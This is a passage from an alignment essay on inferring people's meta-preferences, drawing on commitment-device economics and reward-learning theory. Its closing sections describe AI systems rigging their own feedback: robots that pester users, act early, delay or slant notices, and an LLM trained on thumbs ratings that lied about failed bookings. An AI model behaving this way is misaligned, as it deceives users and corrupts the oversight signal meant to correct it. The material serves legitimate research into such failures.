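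Even after training, each comparison is a choice between two routes and can carry at most one bit. But training can reduce the information lost when the person follows a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes. As a rough measure, if we count every choice that doesn't fit the assumed rule as a random error, an untrained answer carries 0.004 bits to an algorithm that assumes the points rule, and a trained answer carries 0.20. The same untrained answer carries 0.10 bits to an algorithm that assumes the decision rule, so changing the algorithm's assumption would have achieved about half of the improvement without training anyone.

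A better fit also didn't guarantee that the algorithm learned more. After people trained on the points rule, their choices matched it far more often, yet the reward functions that the algorithm inferred from those choices led to good driving less often than before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because the points rule can leave the reward function underdetermined. The participants also had doubts about the rule, rating their agreement with it at an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained on the decision rule.

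Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. This distinction is clear in the driving game because the researchers supplied the scoring system and checked that everyone understood it. Someone choosing between KEEP and CHANGE has no such system. Explaining what each button means improves the code, but training people in how to weigh their present values against other possible ones would come close to making the choice for them.

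### The controls people have now

Feeds can change their users' tastes, and feed settings, though not choices of values, are among the few ways people can already limit an AI's influence on them.

In Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls in a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers. They counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. Similar videos tended to come back. One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, and months later was still getting videos about people who had eaten or drunk something alarming.

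*Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* (Bonggolto) quotes a YouTube spokesperson's complaint that the study failed to "take into account how our systems actually work". The objection has some force, because a person who rejects one video may not object to every similar one. "Not interested" could refer to the video, the channel or the whole genre. "Don't recommend channel" is the least ambiguous of the buttons, which may be partly why it worked best. But it still failed more than half the time, and letting people communicate more doesn't help if the system gives their message little weight.

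Plain language removes the limit on what people can say. *Paper Skygest* (2026) mentions that Instagram has a page where users can choose topics for their feeds. Large language models can now build a whole feed from a written description. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues had 400 people describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half of them then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and described their feed again. Everyone then compared the feeds from their first and second attempts.

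| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interviewer asked people about things they hadn't thought to mention. This didn't increase how much they could communicate, because people in both groups could write whatever they liked. One participant had asked for live scores and sports news without naming any sports. The interviewer asked which ones, and the answer led to a feed without the soccer posts that had filled the first one. Popowski and colleagues call the difficulty of saying what you want an "articulation gap". They found that written advice barely narrowed it, and many people who got that advice saw almost the same feed twice.

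The interviews sometimes drew out too much detail. Some participants found their feeds repetitive, and one who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them, apparently because the other requirements diluted the main one. Interviewed people also gave lower ratings to posts from their first feed than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. The interview may have revealed standards they already had or made them more demanding, and we can't tell which from their ratings. A robot that interviews someone about θ will face the same uncertainty.

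People also need to see what the system has inferred about them. For *PILOT* (2025), Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan built three versions of a tool for controlling Bluesky feeds, each with more controls than the last, and had ten people try all three. The number of controls mattered less to them than whether they could check and correct the results. The sample is small, but the finding fits YouTube, where users pressed buttons and had to guess what the system had inferred.

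*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a feed that would let users do this. They would give instructions in plain language, and the system would keep a log where they could later change each instruction, delete it, or adjust how strongly it applies. The proposal is partly meant for people who habitually click on "addictive" posts that they would rather see less of. They could tell the system to follow their instruction instead of their clicks, much as the smoker hands over the packet. They could also cancel the instruction at ten o'clock, which the smoker can't easily do once the friend has stayed at home.

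Chat assistants already have something similar. Users can write standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and some assistants keep a memory of facts about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people who had donated their data. Users had asked for only 4 per cent of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some phrased differently.

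About half of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined included something psychological, such as a desire, a belief or a fear of failure. They judged 84 per cent of all entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. That may be good enough for recommending restaurants, but one doubtful entry in six is a lot for a robot that relies on the record to decide which values to serve.

Users can review, correct and delete the entries in ChatGPT's memory, so someone could write down which kinds of persuasion they reject and check months later that the words are still there. But only 25 of the 80 users had ever asked ChatGPT to save, change or forget something.

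## Do people's real choices about their future preferences show what they want to want?

Few people write down which influences they accept, but many restrict what they will be able to do later by locking up their savings, staking money on giving up smoking, or blocking apps on their phones. Economists call these commitment devices, and the smoker who leaves a packet with a friend has made a simple one. People who use them decide now what they will be free to do later, when they want something else. If Armstrong's idea can work with real people, we should see it in these choices.

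### A shorter menu

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) split such a decision into two steps. In the morning someone picks a menu, for instance by choosing a restaurant, and at lunchtime they pick a dish from it. Each dish x has a considered value u(x), which is what it would be worth if it were the only option, and a temptation value v(x), which measures its pull at lunchtime. A menu A is then worth

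max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the dishes on the menu. The person eats the dish with the highest u + v. If some other dish is more tempting, resisting it costs them the difference in v.

Suppose salad has a considered value of 5 and no pull, while cake has a considered value of 2 and a pull of 2. Salad alone is worth 5, and cake alone is worth 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If the menu has both, the person eats the salad, because its value plus pull is 5 and the cake's is 4. Resisting the cake subtracts 2, so the menu is worth 3. They would therefore rather go to a restaurant without cake, even though they would eat salad at either place. If the cake's pull were 4, they would eat the cake, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 2, the same as cake alone.

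A person choosing between two restaurants in the morning might turn down the one that offers everything on the other's menu plus a cake, even though they would eat salad at either. Someone who observed only their lunch would not see any sign of temptation, but the morning choice reveals it. Without temptation, they would have no reason to avoid the larger menu, since they could ignore the cake.

Whether this reveals a meta-preference depends on how you interpret it. In an older theory, which goes back to Strotz, people's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, and the morning self chooses the shorter menu to restrict the later one, which ranks θ over θ′. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day but finds it unpleasant to resist cake, so the choice may only express a wish for an easier lunch. A robot would keep the cake off the table under either interpretation.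 But if it could remove the craving instead, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner should welcome that, while Strotz's morning self might not.

### What lunch can't show

Milli studies what a learner can infer from people who fit this model. For example, someone on a diet hides the biscuits at the back of the cupboard but occasionally eats them anyway. A robot that assumes every choice is deliberate will count the lapses as evidence that the person wants biscuits, and may move them to the kitchen table.

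Observing more lunch choices doesn't help. Milli proves that whatever a person chooses, and from whatever menus, someone with exactly the opposite considered ranking could have made the same choices. Here are two such people.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Considered value of salad | 5 | 1 |
| Considered value of cake | 2 | 2 |
| Pull of salad | 0 | 4 |
| Pull of cake | 2 | 2 |
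| Choice when the menu has both | Salad | Salad |
| Worth of salad alone | 5 | 1 |
| Worth of cake alone | 2 | 2 |
| Worth of the menu with both | 3 | 1 |

The second person thinks they ought to have the cake, perhaps because they need to gain weight, but can't resist salad. What people eat depends only on the sum of considered value and pull, which is 5 for salad and 4 for cake in both columns.

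The morning choices do separate them. The first person ranks salad alone above the two-dish menu, and the two-dish menu above cake alone. The second ranks cake alone first and has no preference between the other two menus. For any pair of dishes, a learner only has to ask how the two-dish menu compares with each dish alone. From the answers, it can tell which dish the person would eat, which one tempts them more and which one they would choose if they could rule out the other.

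This is the best case for Armstrong's suggestion, because the earlier choice provides exactly the information missing from the later ones. But Milli's learner also relies on the normative assumption that it should serve the person's morning ranking. It also depends on people foreseeing their temptations and comparing menus without error.

### Reasons to keep the cake

People often want longer menus too. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models someone for whom adding options never makes a menu worse, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Such a person behaves as if they are uncertain about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of someone who doesn't yet know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. If they are equally likely to want either,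 and the dish they want is worth 5 to them and the other 2, then a menu with one dish is worth 3.5 on average, while a menu with both is worth 5.

The same person can be both uncertain about what they will want and tempted by an option. Suppose keeping that option open adds 1.5 to a menu's value for them. If the effort of resisting it subtracts 2, they choose the shorter menu. If the effort subtracts only 1, they choose the longer one, and an observer sees no sign of the temptation. Comparing menu choices with what people later pick can help here. Ahn and Sarver work out what such data look like when people correctly anticipate their own tastes, and when they completely overlook some of them.

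Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, raises the more awkward objection that people may already feel tempted when they choose the menu. A dieter can find a burger restaurant tempting in the morning because they could eat a burger there later. In Noor's model, both considered value and temptation count for less the further off they are, but temptation fades faster.

Suppose the cake's pull is 4 again, so the person would eat it if it were available. The salad-only menu is better by 3 in considered value, and the menu with cake is better by 4 in temptation. Suppose also that each step of delay multiplies considered value by 0.9 and temptation by 0.7. If the person chooses a menu one step ahead, the salad-only menu's advantage is 2.7 and the cake menu's is 2.8, so they keep the cake available. If they choose two steps ahead, the advantages are 2.43 and 1.96, so they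 rule the cake out.

Someone who refuses a commitment may have a worse problem with temptation than someone who accepts it. Noor points to treatments for alcoholism and heroin addiction that work poorly mainly because patients stop taking the medication, although they say they want the treatment. He proposes learning people's considered preferences from their choices about the distant future. Many people take $20 now over $30 in a month, yet prefer $30 in two months to $20 in one, and Noor trusts the second choice. A robot could likewise offer KEEP well before a′ becomes available. But people know less about what they will want in the distant future, which gives them Kreps's reason to keep their options open.

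### When everybody agrees

Economists used the term "revealed meta-preferences" before Armstrong did. Silva-Leander (2011), in a paper of that title, starts from Amartya Sen's criticism that the standard theory of revealed preference assumes people always pursue their own interests. Sen argues that people also act on reasons that don't depend on their own circumstances, which he describes as "preferences over preferences". Silva-Leander asks whether choices can reveal them.

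He concludes that a single person's choices can't show what they want to want. Someone may give to charity out of duty, or because the sight of poverty upsets them, and without more information he treats the two motives as equally likely. He thinks agreement within a group is better evidence. Suppose each of ten people has an independent, even chance of gaining from a proposal. All ten will gain in only one of 1,024 cases, so if they all support it, a shared reason is a much more plausible explanation than ten coinciding interests.

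The argument works only if the interests are independent, and cravings often aren't. Ten smokers at a party who share a craving may well agree to send somebody out for cigarettes. Silva-Leander also has to assume that nobody deceived or pressured the group. Because agreements among more people count for more, he accepts that the decisions of a democracy as large as India would carry more weight than those of almost any other country.

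Silva-Leander's negative answer about individuals weakens Armstrong's argument less than it seems to. He defines a meta-preference as something that members of a group share, so the smoker's private wish not to smoke wouldn't qualify. He also considers only choices between x and y, and the smoker reveals more by choosing a menu, meaning the set of options that will be available later.

In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020) look for meta-preferences in one person's choices. In their model, people choose on the basis of a few attributes, and when a new attribute becomes salient, they decide whether it should matter to them from then on. For example, an employer might decide to ignore applicants' race. Boissonnet and colleagues work out which patterns of choice show that a meta-preference guided such a decision.

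### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Some people do give up access to their savings to limit their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that locked deposits until a date or a total that the client had picked. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its only special feature. 202 of the clients offered the account (28 per cent) opened one.

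After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, relative to clients' earlier savings. The average difference was 411 pesos, or about $8. This average includes the 72 per cent who declined the offer, so the account must have made a larger difference to those who used it.

The survey had also asked clients to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were more likely to open an account. This supports the idea that people who commit themselves know something about their own self-control, although the pattern among men was too weak to be significant. The bank also allowed exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area if clients brought documents, but nobody used these exceptions in the first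 six months. Exceptions like these can let people commit themselves while keeping some of Kreps's flexibility.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment closer to the smoker's packet, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave everyone else's to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered this deal accepted it, but everyone offered the deal, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference remained in surprise tests after a year.

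Commitment is more popular when it is free. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Access to the limits reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, even though nobody paid them to set a limit.

These experiments show that some people want to bind themselves, but not whether they expect to give in to temptation or just dislike resisting it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, distinguished these motives in a laboratory experiment that tempted participants to read a story during a tedious task. Participants ranked three menus: one with only the story option, one without it and one with both options. Between a quarter and a third put the menu with both options in the middle,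 as Gul and Pesendorfer's salad eater would. Toussaert then assigned the menus at random, so some participants who had wanted the story out of reach had to work with it available. Almost all of them resisted it, as they had predicted.

Some people's menu choices follow the theory closely and predict their later behaviour, but others' don't. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) cites another Toussaert experiment, in which only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of changing preferences or costly self-control.

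### More visits, fewer visits

Carrera and colleagues count 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts. Only 17 mention that people might accept them for reasons unrelated to self-control, and only eight discuss this in any depth. Their own experiment tested directly whether people accept contracts for such reasons.

Researchers offered members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer never pays more, so the only sensible reason to choose it is to push one's future self to go to the gym. Yet 49 per cent of members chose it. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64 per cent chose the conditional offer, and when it was 16 visits, 32 per cent did. The study had 1,248 participants.

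Carrera and colleagues also offered members the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Depending on the threshold, between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Somebody might conceivably want to exercise less, but these people can't have been trying to go both more and less often. At the 12-visit threshold, they agreed to lose $80 if they came 11 times and also if they came 12 times.

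Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what a contract is worth, and that some like saying yes or assume researchers wouldn't offer them something bad. Even random misjudgements can make an unpopular contract look more popular than it is. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten, 14 per cent will accept it. Inattention doesn't explain the results, since leaving out everyone who failed a basic check lowered acceptance of the "fewer" contracts only from 31 to 30 per cent. Members also didn't seem to confuse the two contracts, since those who expected to make many visits thought they would meet the "more" target and miss the "fewer" target.

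A second result counts more strongly against the view that accepting a contract shows self-knowledge. On average, members expected to make 11.5 visits without any incentive, but those who received no incentive made 7.2. Before members made their choices, Carrera and colleagues showed some of them their own past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. An improved version of this message made forecasts more realistic and reduced acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points.

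Someone who wants to exercise more may refuse a commitment contract because they know themselves well enough to expect the penalties. Suppose two people both want to exercise more. A gym visit is worth $5 to each of them after allowing for the effort, and the contract charges them $10 if they stay at home. The optimist thinks the contract will raise their chance of a visit from 70 to 95 per cent. They expect to gain 0.25 × 5 = $1.25 and pay 0.05 × 10 = $0.50 in penalties, so they sign. The realist expects a rise from 40 to 65 per cent. Their expected gain is also $1.25, but their expected penalty is $3.50, so they refuse.

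If the optimist's real chances are the same as the realist's, signing costs them $2.25 on average. Something similar happened at the gym. Among members who wanted the 12-visit contract and got it, 35 per cent missed the target, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting it left people $18.69 worse off on average. The contract increased attendance by 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it, but by 4.0 visits among those who had turned it down and were given it anyway.

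Members may still have wanted to go more often than they did. Carrera and colleagues also asked members how much money they would accept instead of a small payment for every visit. Someone who expects to come 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they value it at more, they must also care about the additional visits it will get them to make. By this measure, members valued each additional visit at $1.78 to $3.00 on average, depending on the calculation. The message about overconfidence raised this value, as it should if people were learning about their own self-control.

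A robot might therefore do better to ask what KEEP is worth to someone than whether they want it. Errors in these prices can cancel out across many people, but Armstrong's robot has only one person to ask. At the gym, about a third of the individual estimates were negative, as if those members wanted to go less.

### Taking, refusing and regretting

The gym data give a rough idea of how far a single acceptance should move a learner. Members whose measured wish to go more often was one standard deviation above the average were only about 2 percentage points more likely than average to accept a contract for more visits. A member at that level would accept with a probability of about 51 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent for a member one standard deviation below the average. If a robot starts at even odds about which of these two members it is dealing with, it will be 52 per cent confident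 that it has the keener one after an acceptance and 48 per cent confident after a refusal. With the error rates assumed earlier, the robot was 95 per cent confident after a press of KEEP.

The true relationship is probably stronger, because the individual measure is noisy. Carrera and colleagues also don't claim that their results hold for every kind of commitment. People accept commitments less often when they stake their own money than when they stake money from the researchers, and the Philippine savers gave up access to their own money. *How are preferences revealed?* lists five circumstances when choices are likely to differ from people's real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and consequences spread over time. All but the first apply to the gym contracts. Only the last clearly applies to the smoker, who has been to many parties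 and invented the arrangement without help. A robot should therefore learn more from the smoker's packet than from the gym contracts, and a button that guards against a′ is more like the gym contracts.

A refusal is even more ambiguous than silence is in the one-button game. The person may want to keep their options open, already feel the temptation, or know they would incur the penalty, so a robot shouldn't treat the refusal as permission to tempt them.

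People also break commitments that they meant to keep. In *When Commitment Fails*, another Philippine experiment, low-income savers could commit to regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, 27 per cent accepted the offer. Of these, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low to be effective. A robot that sees someone default has learned that they misjudged how hard saving would be. That is a reason to trust their forecasts less, and perhaps their choice of penalty, but not to conclude that they never wanted to save.

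How a robot should interpret regret depends on when the person feels it. The smoker predicted at eight o'clock that they would want the packet back at ten, so the robot learns nothing new when they do. If they still wish the next morning that they had kept the cigarettes, that is evidence against the earlier choice, because the drinks have worn off and they now know what the evening was like without smoking.

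Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes a test along these lines. He would treat a choice as a guide to someone's welfare if, when their welfare is assessed, they say they would want to repeat it. Gym members who paid the penalty could say whether they would sign again, and their answer from experience should count for more than the original signature. But the test relies on any influence on the person's values wearing off before they are asked, and the effects of a′ don't wear off. Someone who has come to love paperclips will sincerely regret having pressed KEEP, and the robot can't count that regret against the choice without assuming that θ′ should decide.

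### Choosing in advance whom to obey

Psychiatric patients can address this problem explicitly with a commitment device called a self-binding directive. While they are well, they describe the signs of a coming episode of illness and ask clinicians to treat them when those signs appear, even if they object at the time. A person with bipolar disorder might write that when they stop sleeping and start giving away money, the hospital should admit them, however well they say they feel.

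Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people in Britain with bipolar disorder what they thought of such directives, in a survey published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Of the 565 who answered, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, and 89 per cent of those said the main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Twelve per cent were against. Some worried about how directives would work in practice or about human rights, and some thought their wishes during an episode were valid too.

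This is probably the clearest evidence that people can hold the kind of preference Armstrong had in mind. The respondents were saying in which of their own future states others should listen to them, and many knew from experience what those states were like. A written directive can also include far more detail than a button, such as which signs count and which treatments the person refuses in any condition.

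But these survey answers are stated meta-preferences, and people who approve of directives may never write one. The respondents also volunteered for the survey, which was online, so the 82 per cent may not hold for everyone with the diagnosis. They were familiar with the episodes, unlike the effects of a′. A robot that assumed everybody wants their calmer self to decide would also be wrong about roughly 12 per cent of the respondents.

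### Feeds for the person you would like to be

Few people write psychiatric directives, but billions use recommendation systems, which usually learn from what people click. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta and colleagues (2023) built one recommender that served people's actual preferences and another that served the preferences they ideally wanted to have, then compared the two in an experiment with 6,488 participants.

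People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideals, but they felt better off, thought they had spent their time better, were willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that counted only clicks would therefore have picked the version its users valued less.

The result suggests that people mean what they say about what they want to want, since they were more satisfied when a system acted on it. It is less clear whether the satisfaction would last. People may enjoy being treated as readers of serious articles but still return after a month to a feed that shows them what they click on.

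In a later experiment on Twitter, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. Ranking by their stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan posts, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own political side. Whether that improves the feed depends on whether people want to hear from political opponents, which they may not have considered when rating posts one at a time.

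Asking people about everything they see would be exhausting, so Milli's thesis describes a system that relies on one rare but clear signal, a user's request not to see something. The system, implemented on Twitter with millions of users, learns how strongly likes, clicks, replies and other behaviour each indicate that a user values a post by looking at how they relate to these requests. A reply might show interest or anger, for instance, and a click might show only curiosity. The system can then use these more common signals to estimate how much users value posts when they haven't made such a request.

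KEEP could work similarly. A robot that had seen many people make one deliberate choice about influence could learn which everyday actions tend to go with that choice, and use them to estimate what a person would choose before they had the chance to. But if people press KEEP for the same reasons that gym members accepted both contracts, the robot will learn to recognise people who like saying yes.

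Somebody also has to decide that a request not to see a post counts as evidence of value and a late-night click doesn't. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that every repair of this kind requires such a decision, and that the preferences can't supply it. Economists who exclude choices made during addiction must first say what counts as addiction, and anyone who appeals to meta-preferences must likewise say which choices express them.

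## Could the AI steer the very choice that is meant to guard against steering?

Once a press of KEEP counts as evidence about which values to serve, the robot has a stake in which button the person presses. In Armstrong's game it cannot influence that choice, because the players make their first moves simultaneously. Outside the game, a person may have lived with the robot for months before choosing, and may have heard about a′ only from the robot.

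Armstrong had seen this difficulty before he suggested using the first move. In the 2016 post that started his argument with Taylor and Christiano about heroin, he wrote that a robot with explicit meta-preferences would face the same pressure to manipulate what it learns. He later worked out a general theory with three researchers at DeepMind. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it, and so can try to change the feedback a person gives them.

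### Which parent to ask

Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so a child with the banker's reward function scores 10 and a child with the doctor's scores 1. A child who wants a high score therefore hopes to hear "banker". Whether the child can influence the answer depends on what each parent would say.

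| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent changes | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with even odds on banker or doctor | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with even odds, each parent independently | The outcome whenever the parents disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother certainly banker, the father certainly doctor | The outcome, every time | Riggable |

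A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change its expected conclusion, which is the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. It is unriggable if this average stays the same whatever the learner does. To be uninfluenceable, a process must meet a stricter condition, which is that one can write its conclusions in the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

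Here R is a candidate reward function, h is everything the learner has done and observed, and μ ranges over the possible worlds. Each world fixes how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the learner's experience only helps it work out which world it is in.

The child with independent parents fails this stricter test. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. Each certainty is possible only if that career is the right answer in that world. Both careers can't be the right answer, so the child's choice of which parent to ask must be determining it.

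A learner can exploit this even when it can't shift its average conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. Normally it gets its reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, which makes the process unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent chooses to be rewarded for losing. In an example of Taylor's from the 2016 exchange, an AI forces a person to answer a question at random. This also leaves the AI's average conclusion unchanged, but it destroys the information in the answer.

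Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusion after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. This result is only partly reassuring, because the counterpart can have strange rewards. In one counterpart for the child with independent parents, if both parents would answer "banker", the right reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

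Riggable processes are worse, since they can make a learner act against every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. An agent that maximizes its reward under an unriggable process never does this. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages will lead the agent to do it.

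### A pointless question and an avoided one

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a grid of 12 squares. The banker's money is one square north of the starting point and the doctor's stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two careers equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared each agent with one that pursued whichever career she would name if asked.

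In one run, the agents knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The riggable agent also got the money, but its reward function would change only after it asked, so it first walked to the mother and back, and scored 9.5.

In another run, both parents would say "doctor". The comparison agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The riggable agent avoided both parents and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 because banking still had half the weight. It scored −0.1 by the correct reward function.

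The unriggable agent, whose parents answered independently, asked the father because he was closer. It expected an average score of 5.2, but judged by the mother's answers, it scored 2.45 and the comparison agent scored 5.0.

A robot that learns meta-preferences can fail in the same ways. Take the office-supply game with θ = 0.4 and θ′ = 1, and suppose the robot gives the two sets of values equal weight until the person presses a button, then serves whichever set the press indicates. If it can tell that the person would press CHANGE, it will pester them to press it, because the press raises the value it assigns to 90 paperclips from 63 to 90. If the interruption leaves the person 5 worse off by either set of values, a robot that simply acted on its prediction would have spared them that loss.

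If the robot can tell that the person would press KEEP, it expects to do better by acting first. It values 90 paperclips at 63 before the press, but its best batch afterward would be 90 staples, worth 54. So it makes the paperclips while the person is still reading the notice, and the person gets a batch worth 36 to them.

The robot needn't hurry if it can stop the person from finding out about a′, because someone who doesn't know about a′ has little reason to press anything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls an assistant's action observation-interfering if it leaves the human with less informative observations than another available action would. Delaying the notice about a′ would be an example.

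Scaling the scores so that the best possible score under each set of values is 1 solves part of the problem. The robot's expected score is then 1 after either press and 0.83 if it acts without one, so it has no reason to avoid the question or to prefer one answer. But it will still question people who would rather not be asked, and steer them if one answer is slightly more convenient.

### A report or a decision?

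Taylor and Christiano thought Armstrong was criticising a kind of robot that nobody had proposed. They wanted the robot to use a single model, with the person's values fixed beforehand. The robot would then discount any answers it had induced if the model included its effect on what people say, and would have no reason to induce them if the model left that effect out. They couldn't find a case in between where a Bayesian robot, one that updates its probabilities consistently, would have an incentive to manipulate anybody.

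Suppose the robot initially considers θ and θ′ equally likely and can introduce the buttons with either a plain notice or a slanted one. After the plain notice, people who want θ served press KEEP with probability 0.95 and people who want θ′ served press it with probability 0.05, as before. The slanted notice emphasizes the pleasures of paperclips and lowers these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.01. Everyone who doesn't press KEEP presses CHANGE.

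A robot that knows all four figures can't change its average confidence by picking the slanted notice. More people press CHANGE under that notice, but each press is weaker evidence. It leaves the robot 38 per cent confident that it should serve θ, compared with 5 per cent under the plain notice. Since the slanted notice only makes the presses less informative, the robot prefers the plain one. The table gives the robot's expected reward in the office game under each notice.

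| Notice | Robot that allows for the slant | Robot that treats every press as if the notice were plain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Slanted | 66.2 | 79.9 |

The robot in the right-hand column is the kind that worried Armstrong. It uses one model to predict what people will do and another to infer their values from it. It correctly predicts that the slanted notice will make almost 80 per cent of people press CHANGE, but treats each of those presses as sincere. So it chooses the slanted notice, expecting 79.9, but gets only 66.2 by the values that people wanted it to serve.

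Taylor and Christiano found it odd to have two models, because a robot that can predict the presses could use the same model to interpret them. Armstrong answered, much as he had about the forced heroin, that predicting behaviour doesn't reveal values. If someone says they are maximally happy because they were ordered to at gunpoint, a robot that assumes people are perfectly rational will conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

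The two sides disagree about whether designers can model in advance how a person's settled values lead to their actions, including their actions after being manipulated. Christiano agreed that this is very difficult, but pointed out that Armstrong's own proposals seemed to need such a model too. Armstrong said he hadn't yet seen a decent one.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give each side some support. They show that, under certain assumptions, a robot learning about a fixed reward function has no reason to influence the person's feedback except to make it more informative. But because the robot never observes the true reward, it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to it. The designers have to specify that relationship, and the usual assumption of noisy rationality doesn't describe feedback that the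 robot has tampered with. In the example with the notices, the robot could learn by watching people that the slanted notice makes 80 per cent of them press CHANGE, but not how many of those people had wanted θ served.

Christiano's argument also requires the person to have a ranking of θ and θ′ before the notice appears. The smoker has one, but someone who has never thought about a′ may form a ranking only while reading the notice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people assembled their preferences when asked for them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. If a person has no ranking beforehand, pressing KEEP is a decision rather than a report of an existing preference, and a robot that words the notice helps to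 create the preference it is supposed to learn.

### Training on thumbs

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings just makes highly rated responses more likely. It doesn't treat a rating as evidence of values the user already had, so it doesn't meet Christiano's condition.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

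In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. The model learned to tell users the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the plan has no failed booking to complain about, so the model avoids a bad rating, much as the agent on the grid avoided its parents.

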